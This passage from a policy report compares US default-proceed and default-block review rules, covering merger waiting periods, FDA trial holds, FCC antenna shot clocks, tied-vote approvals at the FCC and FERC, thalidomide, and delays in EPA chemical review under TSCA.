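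Agency staff who cannot yet tell whether there is a problem can use either a second request or a clinical hold to get more time. But a second request leaves the default-proceed rule in place. Even if the agency is still undecided, the companies may close the deal 30 days after they comply, unless the agency persuades a federal judge to block it. An FDA official can keep a trial on hold without going to court.

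The Act also preserves the government's power to sue after the waiting period ends, so it can still challenge a merger that closed on day 31 as unlawful, even if the agencies raised no objection during that period.

### Why a short wait can be enough

Drug trials usually expose more people at each phase. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people under close monitoring, Phase 2 no more than several hundred, and Phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. If a reviewer misses a problem in the investigational new drug application (IND), the drug therefore reaches only a small, monitored group at first. The FDA can then order a hold by telephone, after which no new volunteers may receive the drug and those already taking it should normally stop. If the agency finds an immediate and substantial danger to health, it can terminate the IND at once and offer the sponsor a hearing afterwards.

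A merger has no small first stage, because ownership changes in a single day. The case for letting it proceed is instead that higher prices or poorer service take time to appear, and that the government can later ask a court to break up the company or change how it operates.

In both systems the filing follows a set format, so reviewers know where to look, and most filings need no action. Requiring reviewers to sign off on each one would use up staff time on deals and trials that nobody wanted to stop.

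The FDA can still miss risks in its 30-day review. Reviewers see the sponsor's plan and existing data, but some harms emerge only when people take the drug. A hold imposed after an injury can protect later volunteers but cannot undo the harm. Sponsors may also significantly alter a trial's direction or scope once it is under way, as the FDA acknowledged in 1987.

Once merging companies have combined their staff, products and systems, a court that orders them apart years later can't restore the two original businesses. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, after the FTC had investigated the deal and let it through. The FTC sued to undo the purchase in December 2020. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the agency, finding that it had not proved that Meta (formerly Facebook) still held a monopoly. The FTC had kept its power to sue, but the market had changed in the 13 years since the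 purchase.

### Both clocks in the 2025 shutdown

When the government shut down on October 1, 2025, the FTC announced that it would still accept merger filings and that waiting periods would continue, but that it would not grant early termination, according to Cooley. Foley & Lardner explained that the agencies could not have paused the 30-day period because Congress had set it by statute. The FTC's premerger office worked from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., according to Hunton's *Impact of US Government Shutdown on HSR Filings* (2025). *HSR Filings During the Shutdown* (2025), a post for deal lawyers, added that the office's staff would not answer questions.

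Companies with simple deals therefore lost the chance to finish early, and fewer reviewers had to examine difficult deals by the same deadline. Epstein Becker Green's *HSR Filings During the Government Shutdown* (2025) said it was unclear whether the FTC would have enough staff to review filings substantively. For a deal filed on October 1, the first 30 days ended on October 31, almost two weeks before the government reopened.

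National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice (DOJ) Accepting Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR)* reported that, during an earlier government shutdown, the FTC would keep working on a merger if failing to challenge it before closing would substantially impair the government's position. That test implies that suing after a merger closes is sometimes a poor substitute for challenging it beforehand.

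For drug trials, the 30 days in section 312.40 run from the date the FDA receives the IND, with no exception for a shutdown. On that wording, an IND received on September 30, 2025 would have taken effect on October 30, during the shutdown, unless the FDA had ordered a hold.

*HSR hibernation*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, quotes the FTC's January 2024 shutdown plan, under which the premerger office would have closed and refused new filings. In the shutdowns of 2018 and 2018–19, the agencies had accepted filings and let the waiting periods run. The 2024 plan would not have changed the statute's 30-day period, but no company could have started it. An agency that can refuse filings can therefore turn a default-proceed rule into a default-block rule without any change in the law.

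## Permits deemed granted: FCC shot clocks and approvals by tied vote

Some US laws let a merger close or a drug trial start once 30 days have passed, without anyone approving it. Others go further and treat the reviewer's silence as approval. The FCC, the federal telecoms regulator, has set local governments several deadlines for deciding on wireless antennas. These make a useful comparison because they are similar, but only one ends in a deemed approval. The FCC and the federal energy regulator also each let one of their own deadlines pass after a tied vote. In both cases opponents challenged the outcome in court, although the agency had not made a decision.

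### Deadlines for city halls

A company that wants to build a cell tower or attach an antenna to a lamp post usually needs a permit from the city or county. Section 332(c)(7) of the Communications Act leaves that decision with local governments, but they may not effectively prohibit wireless service, and they must act on an application "within a reasonable period of time". Anyone adversely affected by a violation has 30 days to sue, and the court must decide quickly.

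Congress did not say how long a reasonable period was, so the FCC set specific deadlines in 2009. The industry calls them shot clocks, after the timer in basketball. The FCC added more in 2014 and 2018. The FCC's *Build America* (2025), a proposal for further rules, recounts most of this history.

| FCC rule | What the company wants to do | Days | If the locality has not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
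| 2009 ruling | Add antennas to an existing structure | 90 | Presumed failure to act; the company may sue |
| 2009 ruling | Anything else, such as a new tower | 150 | Presumed failure to act; the company may sue |
| 2014 rules | Make a modest change to an existing tower or base station | 60 | Deemed granted once the company gives written notice |
| 2018 order | Put small antennas on an existing structure | 60 | Presumed failure to act and presumed ban on service; the company may sue |
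| 2018 order | Put small antennas on a new structure | 90 | Presumed failure to act and presumed ban on service; the company may sue |

Suppose a company applies on March 1 to attach a small antenna to an existing pole, and the city has not answered when its 60 days run out on April 30. Under the 2018 order, the company still has no permit. It has 30 days to sue, and the city's lateness will count against the city in court. If the company had instead applied to replace equipment on a tower it already uses, the 2014 rules would also give the city 60 days, but the company could write to the city on May 1 to say that the time had passed and would have its permit from then on. If the city thought the request never qualified for this treatment, the city would have to sue.

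So missing the same 60-day deadline leads to a default-block rule with a presumption attached in one case and a default-proceed rule in the other. Much of the difference comes from what the city was allowed to decide. Under section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act of 2012, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a change that doesn't substantially alter the dimensions of an existing tower or base station. The FCC defined "substantially" with limits on added height and width, on digging outside the site, on spoiling a tower's disguise (some are built to look like pine trees), and on breaking conditions the locality had imposed. A city that misses this deadline has only failed to confirm that the request stays within these limits, and if it does, the company was entitled to the permit anyway.

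A city can lawfully refuse a new tower, however, so an application it fails to act on might be one it had good reason to deny. The FCC considered deemed grants for small antennas in 2018 and said "there may be merit" in them, but decided that the new deadlines should be enough. It reserved the right to reconsider if they weren't.

The 2018 order strengthened the presumption. Under the 2009 ruling, a city that missed its deadline was presumed to have failed to act. Under the 2018 order, a city that misses its deadline for a small antenna is also presumed to have prohibited wireless service, which the Act forbids separately. The FCC expected late cities to issue their permits without further delay, and expected judges to order them to do so if they didn't, except in extraordinary circumstances. But it left the remedy in each case to the courts.

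### What the courts made of the clocks

Texas cities challenged the 2009 deadlines, arguing that Congress had given the FCC no authority over this part of the Act. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the majority held that this applied even to the extent of the agency's own power. The deadlines survived, but the Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, so a court reviewing a new shot clock would have to decide for itself what the Act allows.

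Local governments challenged the deemed grant in *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015), arguing that the federal government was forcing their officials to issue permits, which the Tenth Amendment does not allow. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, rejected the argument because the permits were granted automatically, without requiring the officials to do anything.

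Local governments and wireless companies both challenged the 2018 order in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020). The local governments argued that most of them could not meet the new deadlines. The Ninth Circuit upheld the deadlines, emphasizing that they "only create presumptions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). JD Supra's *5G Infrastructure Decision Mixed for Local Governments* reported that the court also rejected the wireless companies' argument that the FCC should have adopted deemed grants. The court found that the FCC had reasonably explained why it preferred presumptions.

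The Fourth Circuit upheld deemed grants for requests that a city had no right to refuse, and the Ninth Circuit upheld short deadlines that a city could still justify missing. Neither decision covers a rule that would automatically approve a new tower when the city might have had good grounds to refuse it, so wider use of deemed grants could still be challenged.

### What a presumption is worth

Companies that sue over a missed shot clock do not always win an immediate permit. In 2022 a federal judge in New York found that the town of Colonie had taken too long on AT&T's application for a small antenna, and ordered the town to approve it immediately and issue every permit it needed. A year later a judge in California found that Berkeley had not justified its delay on a Verizon application, but refused to order the permit straight away. The judge postponed the decision on a remedy until another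 of Verizon's claims was settled.

A city can also meet the deadline by refusing. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the network company Extenet had agreed to extend the time for one application, and the city denied the application as incomplete on the last day. The judge found no violation of the shot clock, so a deemed-grant rule would not have helped Extenet.

State legislatures can attach harsher consequences to a missed deadline. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit ruled, in a dispute over a tower in Culpeper County, Virginia, that under a Virginia statute a locality must approve or disapprove an application by the deadline or lose the power to act on it. In *Brock* and *Barnhart*, the Supreme Court had declined to infer that consequence from a federal deadline that did not specify one, so the effect of missing a deadline depends heavily on the statute's wording.

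### The push for more deemed grants

On September 30, 2025, the FCC asked the public whether its wireless deadlines were working and whether it should reconsider its 2018 decision against deemed grants. It was unsure of the legal basis for deemed grants, but raised the possibility that unreasonable delay amounts to an illegal prohibition on service. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged the FCC to adopt deemed grants for every wireless shot clock, to end what it called "litigation-first approaches". The Chamber also wanted certain safety upgrades, such as backup generators, to be approved automatically after 15 days.

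Most of the opposition came from municipalities, counties and state associations. Arlington, Boston, Dallas and other cities asked for 15 more days to reply to the industry's comments, and the FCC (2026) refused in January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026), the agency planned for final rules to take effect on November 2, 2026, though it said all such dates could change.

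The FCC has been more cautious with fiber and other cables. Rules it proposed on June 25 (FCC, 2026) would give local governments 120 days to act, after which the agency would presume that they had "effectively prohibited" service, according to Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*. Broadband Breakfast's *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting* (2026) reports that the company could then challenge the delay at the FCC. This is the 2018 approach, except that the FCC rather than a judge would hear the complaint first.

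The cities object that their reviews keep construction safe, and that the FCC can override local rules only to protect telecommunications service, a legal category that does not include broadband. The FCC answers that fiber can also carry telephone calls. *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting* (Neenan, 2026) reports that a group of 21 cities and counties called the industry's ideas "unsound and potentially dangerous". Their lawyer added that the industry had collected few complaints for a country with so many local governments.

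The industry's own evidence partly supports him. USTelecom, a trade group that wants deadlines of 60 and 90 days, reported that one nationwide provider received the vast majority of its permits within 90 days. If that is typical, deemed grants would mostly affect the small minority of applications that take longer. Some of those are slow because an office is disorganized or hostile, and others because the site is difficult, but a deadline treats them alike.

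Congress has considered a bill that would settle the FCC's legal question. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026) reproduces its text. The bill would keep the wireless deadlines of 60, 90 and 150 days and add a deemed grant to each. If a locality neither grants nor denies a request in time, the request would be granted on the day the locality receives the company's written notice of the failure, and the company would need nothing more from the locality. Other provisions are meant to stop localities from avoiding the deadline in the usual ways. One deadline would cover all the related local permits, a moratorium couldn't pause it, and a locality that asked for missing documents would have to cite the published rule that requires them. FCC regulations under these provisions would bind the courts, restoring some of the protection the agency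 lost in 2024.

The committee approved the bill 26 to 24 in December 2025, but it stalled after local governments lobbied against it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill* (2026) reported that cities objected to letting a company build just because an office had missed a deadline, and that a Senate permitting package had taken up only a narrow part of the bill. In December 2026 the bill's sponsor conceded that it would not pass in that Congress (Neenan, *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill*, 2026). Democrats, who opposed it, were due to take control of Congress the following month.

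### A petition granted by a tied vote

The FCC is itself subject to a deemed-grant rule. A telecoms company can petition it for forbearance, which means that the agency stops applying a regulation to that company. The FCC has a year to respond and can extend the deadline by 90 days, as the D.C. Circuit (2006) explained in another case. If the FCC "does not deny" the petition in that time, the petition "shall be deemed granted".

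Verizon asked for forbearance from several rules on its broadband services, including the part of the Communications Act that governs telephone companies as common carriers. One of the FCC's five seats was vacant, and the four commissioners split two to two on a staff draft order that would have granted only part of the request. When the deadline passed in March 2006, the FCC announced in a press release that Verizon's petition had been granted by law, so Verizon received everything it had asked for.

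Sprint Nextel, other competitors and New Jersey's advocate for utility customers sued. They argued first that the FCC had in effect denied the petition, because a tied vote leaves things as they were, as it does in a legislature or an appeals court. Judge Randolph rejected this in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission and United States of America* (2007). The court reasoned that the tie meant the FCC had not acted, and that Congress had granted the petition by deciding in advance what should follow if the FCC did nothing.

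As a fallback, they argued that the grant was arbitrary and the court should set it aside. But a court reviewing an agency's decision examines the agency's reasons, and here the FCC had given none. The commissioners had published individual statements, but these were not the FCC's own reasons. Even the two who had voted for the draft had not wanted to grant the whole petition, so their reasons could not justify the result.

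The competitors warned that the FCC could now avoid review of any petition it wanted to grant by not acting on it. Randolph replied that Congress had chosen this system and that nobody had shown bad faith. He also acknowledged that the court would be unable to review what might be the hardest cases, those that divided the commissioners equally. The losing side had no right to appeal a tie, though it could have appealed an ordinary majority decision.

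### Electricity prices that nobody approved

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity prices. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility's new rate normally takes effect after 60 days' notice unless FERC intervenes. The 60 days are a waiting period, so if FERC does not act, the rate takes effect without any finding that it is fair. To act, FERC needs at least three members present and the votes of a majority of them, as the D.C. Circuit noted in 2023.

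In February 2014 ISO New England, which runs New England's power grid, held an auction to pay power plants for being available in a later year. Fallback pricing rules raised the region's costs. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Connecticut's attorney general told FERC that the prices resulted from market power, because suppliers faced too little competition. The four sitting commissioners split two to two on whether to approve the filing or order a hearing, and the 60-day deadline passed. The next day FERC's secretary issued a notice that the rates had taken effect "by operation of law", according to the law firm Akin Gump.

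The challengers argued that the tie had in effect rejected their complaint. The commissioners who blocked a hearing believed that FERC had no authority to examine the prices from an auction whose rules it had already approved. Public Citizen called this a legal mistake of the kind courts routinely correct. But Judge Brown (2016), in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, dismissed the case without deciding whether it was a mistake, because the secretary's notices were not orders of the commission.

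The challengers also could not treat FERC's silence as an unlawful failure to act. The Troutman Energy Report (2016) explained that the Act does not oblige FERC to order a hearing or to stop an unfair rate from taking effect, so FERC had not neglected any duty. A default-proceed rule can therefore close off both routes to court, because there is no decision to review and the regulator had no duty to make one. The law firm Steptoe reported that the judges regretted the outcome.

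The challengers could still file a complaint asking FERC to change the rates, but they would have to prove that the existing rates were unfair. If FERC had ordered a hearing on the original filing, the party that filed the rates would have had to prove that they were fair. FERC could also have suspended the new rates and made them refundable, a protection customers lost when the deadline passed.

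In 2018 Congress added section 205(g) to the Federal Power Act. If FERC lets the 60 days expire because its members are tied two to two, owing to a vacancy, illness or recusal, or because it has too few members to act, its inaction counts as an order accepting the rate. Opponents can then ask FERC to reconsider and, if that fails, go to court. Each commissioner must also explain their views in writing on the record, which supplies the reasons that were missing in Verizon's case.

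The new provision was first tested in court over a 2021 filing by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region. The filing changed how PJM's auctions treated power plants that received state subsidies, and it took effect after FERC's commissioners tied. Those who sued included associations of power producers and Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In 2023 the Third Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Roth, reviewed this "action by inaction" under the same deferential standard as an ordinary FERC order, considered the commissioners' statements as part of the record, and upheld the result. The challengers lost, but this time a court had considered their arguments. The new rules had been in force for about two years by then, so the right to sue did little to limit their effect in the meantime.

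### What a default-proceed law has to settle

Lawmakers who write a default-proceed rule need to decide who announces that the deadline has passed. Under the 2014 antenna rules and the House bill, the company must write to the locality before its permit begins. This gives the permit a clear starting date and tells the locality that it missed the deadline, though by then it is too late to refuse. Neither requires the company to tell the public, so a neighbor might learn of a deemed grant only when construction starts, even though the House bill requires a locality to publish a denial on the day it makes one. If other people have a limited time to object, that time should run from a public notice.

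A default-proceed rule also needs to specify what conditions come with the permission. Reviewers often want to approve with conditions, but when the deadline lapses, the permission takes effect without the ones they wanted. Verizon escaped the limits that half the commissioners had been ready to impose, and New England's customers lost the chance of refunds. Some conditions can survive automatically. For example, a company with a deemed grant under the 2014 rules must still follow general building and safety codes. A statute could go further and attach any conditions the reviewer had proposed in writing before the deadline, so a late reviewer would lose its veto but keep the safeguards it had already worked out.

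Whether outsiders can challenge an approval by default depends on whether the law treats silence as a decision. Applicants seldom need to challenge one, since they already have what they wanted. Neighbors, competitors and customers do, but after *Sprint Nextel* and *Public Citizen* they can't count on a court to let them. Section 205(g) is a good but narrow model. It covers ties and a shortage of commissioners, but it would not help if a fully staffed FERC never acted on a filing.

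A right to sue is of little use without a record for the judge to read. Commissioners who tie can write down their reasons, but an office that never reviewed the application has none, and a judge applying the usual test would find nothing to uphold. Similarly, a locality that refuses an antenna must support its refusal with substantial evidence in a written record, but it needs no evidence if it never rules on the application. Lawmakers could require the reviewer to publish its staff's analysis, however incomplete, soon after the deadline, or direct the court to judge the activity on the applicant's own filing, but the House bill does neither.

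## Drugs and chemicals: two US regimes that moved to affirmative clearance

After the tied vote over New England's electricity prices, Congress kept the 60-day default and gave opponents a way to challenge it in court. For new drugs and new chemicals, Congress removed the default-proceed rule, which had let a company go ahead if the reviewer stayed silent. Companies have needed affirmative clearance, an express decision that they may begin, since 1962 for drugs and 2016 for chemicals.

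| Law | Reviewer's time limit | If the reviewer is late | What a lapse costs the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1938 Act | 60 days | The company may sell the drug | Nothing |
| Drugs, since 1962 | 180 days | The company waits | Nothing |
| Chemicals, 1976 Act | 90 days | The company may start production | Nothing |
| Chemicals, since 2016 | 90 days | The company waits | The review fee |

### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

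In 1937 the Massengill company sold a medicine it had never tested for toxicity, and 107 people died. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, the company's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for solutions containing alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to apply to the FDA before marketing a new drug. The agency had 60 days to reject an application if it was not satisfied that the drug was safe. Otherwise the application took effect and sales could begin. The FDA could postpone the effective date to no later than 180 days after filing.

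In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that Germans could already buy without a prescription and that doctors often gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA assigned the file to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer, along with a chemist and a pharmacologist. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, the chemist spotted translation errors in the German documents, and Kelsey found the clinical studies incomplete. The pharmacologist thought the animal studies were a poor guide to the danger for people, because animals absorb the drug badly.

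She therefore told the company that its application was incomplete, which neither approved nor rejected it and gave the FDA another 60 days (Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*). Company staff visited her office and phoned constantly, and every 60 days she asked for more data (WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026)). One of her concerns was that thalidomide sedated people but did not put animals to sleep, even in huge doses. She suspected that different bodies processed it differently, and she had seen drugs affect pregnant rabbits differently from other rabbits.

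By declaring the application incomplete, Kelsey could restart the count whenever the company's answers fell short, so a rule with a 180-day limit allowed a hold with no fixed end. This mattered because a single postponement would have run out in March 1961, and doctors did not publicly connect thalidomide with birth defects until late that year. The company withdrew its application once the harm was clear. By then, thalidomide had injured thousands of babies in Western Europe.

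Under the default-proceed rule, thalidomide stayed off sale in the United States only because a reviewer read the file and wrote to the company in every 60-day window. If she had fallen ill or had too many files to read, the company could have started selling on day 61.

### Express approval and its goal dates

The Kefauver-Harris amendments, which became law on October 10, 1962, required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and replaced automatic clearance on a set date with express approval. Under section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, nobody may sell a new drug unless an approval is in effect. The FDA has 180 days after filing, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing on whether to approve it. The section sets no consequence if the agency does neither in time.

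In practice the FDA works to different dates. Companies have paid fees for drug reviews since 1992, and in return the agency commits to performance goals in letters to Congress. It aims to decide 90% of standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting the file for review, which happens about 60 days after the file arrives. For priority applications the goal is six months.

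Investors follow these goal dates closely, and researchers have found that approvals bunch just before them, but they are bare deadlines, so a company still may not sell its drug if the FDA misses one. The goal covers 90% of applications, so the FDA can be late on a particular drug and still keep its promise. Its overall record matters more, because Congress must renew the fee programme every five years and the industry negotiates over the terms. The current programme runs until September 2027.

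The FDA therefore applies opposite defaults to the same drug at different stages. If the agency does not respond, a first trial can begin, but the finished drug stays off the market.

The main reason is that a first trial is small and closely monitored, with larger trials and a marketing review still to come, whereas marketing approval is the last checkpoint. After approval, any doctor can prescribe the drug to people whom no researcher is monitoring, and an uncommon side effect may take years to notice.

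Reviewers of a proposed first trial decide whether it is reasonable to start collecting evidence, which they can often tell from the plan and the animal data. Reviewers of a marketing application judge the evidence itself, usually from several trials, so their silence after a fixed period is more likely to mean that they haven't finished.

These reasons depend on trials staying small. While its application was pending, Richardson-Merrell gave thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, some of whom had babies with birth defects. The company called this research, but it looked more like early marketing. Kelsey's 60-day resets could not prevent this distribution because they applied only to sales. The 1962 amendments also strengthened the FDA's control over experimental drugs.

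### Chemicals before and after June 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires a company to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice before making a new chemical. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that under the original Act the company could start production 90 days later unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA made a formal determination on only about 20% of submissions. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review and let those chemicals go to market, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

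The Lautenberg Act of 2016 ended that. Section 5 of TSCA now lets a company start production only after EPA has reviewed its notice and made a determination. If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production may start at once, even if part of the 90 days remains. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must ban or limit the chemical. It must also impose limits if it has too little information to judge, or if the chemical may present an unreasonable risk.

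Congress changed the default and the workload together. EPA now had to reach a finding on every notice, which it estimates multiplied its work by about five. Any slowdown after 2016 reflects both changes. Reviews might have been much faster if the law had kept the old light screening for harmless chemicals while still requiring EPA to sign off on each one.

The new law took effect when President Obama signed it on June 22, 2016, while several hundred chemicals were already under review (EPA 2016). The agency applied the new requirement to them and restarted 334 reviews, according to a law firm's account, *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*. By January 2017, about 600 submissions were waiting.

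### Ten years of late reviews

GAO measured how long EPA took over the premanufacture notices that it finished each year:

| Year | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

GAO reported that EPA finished 66% of reviews on time in the second half of 2016, but GAO started counting on June 22, so no review completed by the end of that year could have taken longer than 192 days. GAO's percentages also leave out unfinished reviews. In May 2022, 10% of the notices companies submitted in 2018 were still open.

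There are no matching figures from before the change. The best comparison is that companies could once start producing most new chemicals after 90 days, but since 2017 they have been able to do so for only a small minority.

EPA met its deadline much more often for microbes. Companies that want to make a new industrial microorganism file a different notice, under the same section and the same default-block rule. From 2017 to 2022, EPA finished between 65% and 97% of those reviews each year within 90 days. There were only a few dozen a year, and they may be easier to judge, but the agency could meet the deadline under that rule when the work was manageable.

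EPA blamed a staff shortage. Its chemicals office had 305 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal year 2022 but thought it needed 374, and in June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had only two human health risk assessors. EPA also had to redo many assessments when companies sent information late. GAO accepted that resources mattered but criticised EPA for not planning its workforce properly. GAO's follow-up in January 2025 found that the programme also lacked a systematic way to manage its performance. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) described the follow-up as siding with the manufacturers.

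Management changes can speed up part of the process. EPA (2025) said it had raised its output of risk assessments for low-volume chemicals, which go through a shorter review, from 15 a month to 53. But an assessment is only one step, and the overall queue has barely changed, from 564 cases on April 1, 2025 to 571 on June 1, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

The outcomes show what companies were waiting for. Between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA's statistics list 2,267 completed notices:

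| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| Production allowed without restrictions | 777 |
| Production allowed with restrictions | 1,001 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 |
| Production not allowed, at least until the company supplied more information | 23 |

A federal appeals court later struck down nine of the 23 orders that stopped production. EPA therefore hardly ever refused a chemical, but it attached conditions to more than half of those it allowed. Under the old rule, if EPA had missed its deadline, those chemicals would have been allowed without the conditions. EPA would probably have restricted some of them anyway, as it also restricted chemicals before 2016. The withdrawn notices are harder to interpret, because a company might have expected a refusal or grown tired of waiting.

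### Whose delay is it?

The chemical industry and health groups interpret the backlog of new chemical reviews very differently. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reported that, on May 28, 2026, 416 of 453 new chemicals under review had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. At a House hearing in January 2026, the council's witness said 70% of its members had introduced new chemicals outside the United States because of the delays, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Another witness said his company had nine notices pending from 2020 and 2021, one for a biodegradable substance.

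Industry groups also told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review can prolong people's exposure to something worse. The EPA official in charge of the programme agreed in 2022 that this is sometimes true. A default-block rule can therefore do harm when a new chemical would replace a worse one, but EPA may not know whether it would until it has done the review.

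The Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups blame the companies for the delays. In EDF's *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, they counted 278 cases that had waited over a year by April 2025 and said all of them were waiting for industry to act. The company was disputing EPA's assessment in 78 of these cases, had not signed an order in 75, and was negotiating an order's terms with EPA in another 75. In the remaining 50, EPA was waiting for the company to take some other step.

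This puts too much of the blame on companies, since both sides can prolong a dispute or negotiation. EPA's own count for the same week lists only 154 cases as being with the companies, even including low-volume chemicals and other exemptions, so EPA must have regarded at least 124 of EDF's cases as its own to move forward. The industry's count puts too much of the blame on EPA, because a notice that is 400 days old counts as late whether the company spent a year producing test data or nobody at EPA has opened it.

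The industry says the law requires EPA to finish its review within 90 days, which EDF calls a myth. The statute says that EPA "shall" make its determination within the review period, so EPA does have a duty to meet the deadline. But EDF is right that missing it no longer lets anyone start production.

The council also points to a fall in premanufacture notices, from 589 in fiscal year 2015 to 167 in 2024, which it links to the 2016 law and the uncertainty that followed. But filings dropped by about half between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2019, from 371 to 178, and EPA's first rule charging higher fees under the new law came out in October 2018, as fiscal 2019 began. Some companies may have filed early to avoid the fees, and others may have dropped marginal products. The delays probably discouraged some filings too, but we can't separate their effect from that of the fees using these totals.

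### Penalties that fall on the agency's fees

Congress requires EPA to refund the company's fee if it misses the deadline for a chemical review, and EPA must still make a determination. EPA can keep the fee if it certifies that the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the process.

The fee is $37,000 for most companies and $6,480 for small ones. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases Final TSCA Fees Rule* reproduces EPA's estimates of about 216 notices a year and 11 full refunds worth $315,440 in total. Some of those refunds may be for reasons other than a late review, but 11 is still far fewer than one would expect if EPA repaid every company whose review ran past 90 days.

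Most reviews that run past 90 days are not legally late, because EPA's rules let a company voluntarily suspend the review period. EPA told GAO that it had obtained suspensions in almost all cases. It found only 22 exceptions between June 2016 and July 2022 and attributed them to data-entry errors. In 20 of those, the decision came no more than a week late. The agency had formally extended a review period for good cause only once, after the government shutdown of 2018–19. Unlike a suspension, a formal extension requires published reasons, and a company can challenge it in court.

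Companies agree to suspensions for much the same reason that issuers of securities give up their 20-day date. A company that insists on day 90 may get a refund, but it still can't start production, and EPA may impose strict limits based on whatever information it has. With more time, the company can send better data or negotiate. EPA also has reason to ask for suspensions, because it must issue any order limiting a chemical at least 45 days before the review period ends. If staff find a problem on day 60, they need more time before they can issue an order.

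Even when EPA owes a refund, it is a weak incentive. The agency loses the same $37,000 whether it is a day or three years late, so the refund gives it no reason to hurry after day 91. The refund also takes money from an office that mainly blames its delays on having too few staff. An industry group complained that EPA's fee rule had overlooked the duty to refund fees for late reviews (Bergeson & Campbell's *Inside EPA Quotes NCC*).

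President Trump ordered a different fee penalty for nuclear licensing in May 2025. In an executive order, he directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines. The commission must decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within one year on an application to keep an existing one running. The clock may stop only if the applicant is at fault. The commission charges applicants by the hour for its staff's work, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping how much the commission can collect. The order gave the commission until November 2026 to finish the necessary rules.

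A cap avoids one of the refund's problems, because the agency keeps what it has earned and loses only the pay for extra hours, but it may create a new one. Once the commission reaches the cap on an application, further hours are unpaid, so a short-staffed office could reasonably set that application aside for one that still brings in money. A penalty that grew with each week of delay would avoid this, but it would drain the budget fastest when the agency was most overloaded.

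Neither penalty changes the default, and the loss to the agency is tiny beside what a delayed reactor costs its owner.

### Proposals to change the chemicals law again

EPA's authority to collect these fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, which gave Congress a reason to reopen TSCA. If the authority lapses, EPA will have no new fees to refund, so the only penalty for lateness will end. House and Senate committees both released draft amendments in early 2026 and held hearings on them, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

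The U.S. House of Representatives' *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would keep the default-block rule. A company would still need a determination before starting production, but EPA would face more pressure to make one. It would have to assign staff within 10 days and meet the company within 30. If it missed the deadline, the head of EPA would have to personally explain why in writing. At recent rates, that could mean well over a hundred explanations a year.

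The draft would also make it harder for EPA to avoid refunding fees. A company could ask to suspend its review for at most 180 days, and EPA could keep the fee only if the company had delayed the process "intentionally" rather than "unduly". Suspensions hide most of the lateness today, so capping them might do more to make the deadline binding than any of the new paperwork. But the cap could hurt companies that need a year to finish a safety test, unless they could withdraw the notice and file again.

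Other changes concern the burden of proof. EPA would have to find that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not to occur. Under present law, if EPA lacks the information to judge a chemical, it "shall" issue an order limiting it, and the change would replace "shall" with "may". A company might then be able to start making a chemical that EPA had said it couldn't evaluate, if the agency chose not to issue an order. The company would still have waited for a decision, but the public would learn little from that decision about whether the chemical was safe.

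The Senate draft focuses on new chemicals and would extend the fee authority by 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). Environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). Members of Congress split along party lines over the House draft. In late March, neither draft had become a formal bill.

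### A European ban on permits by silence

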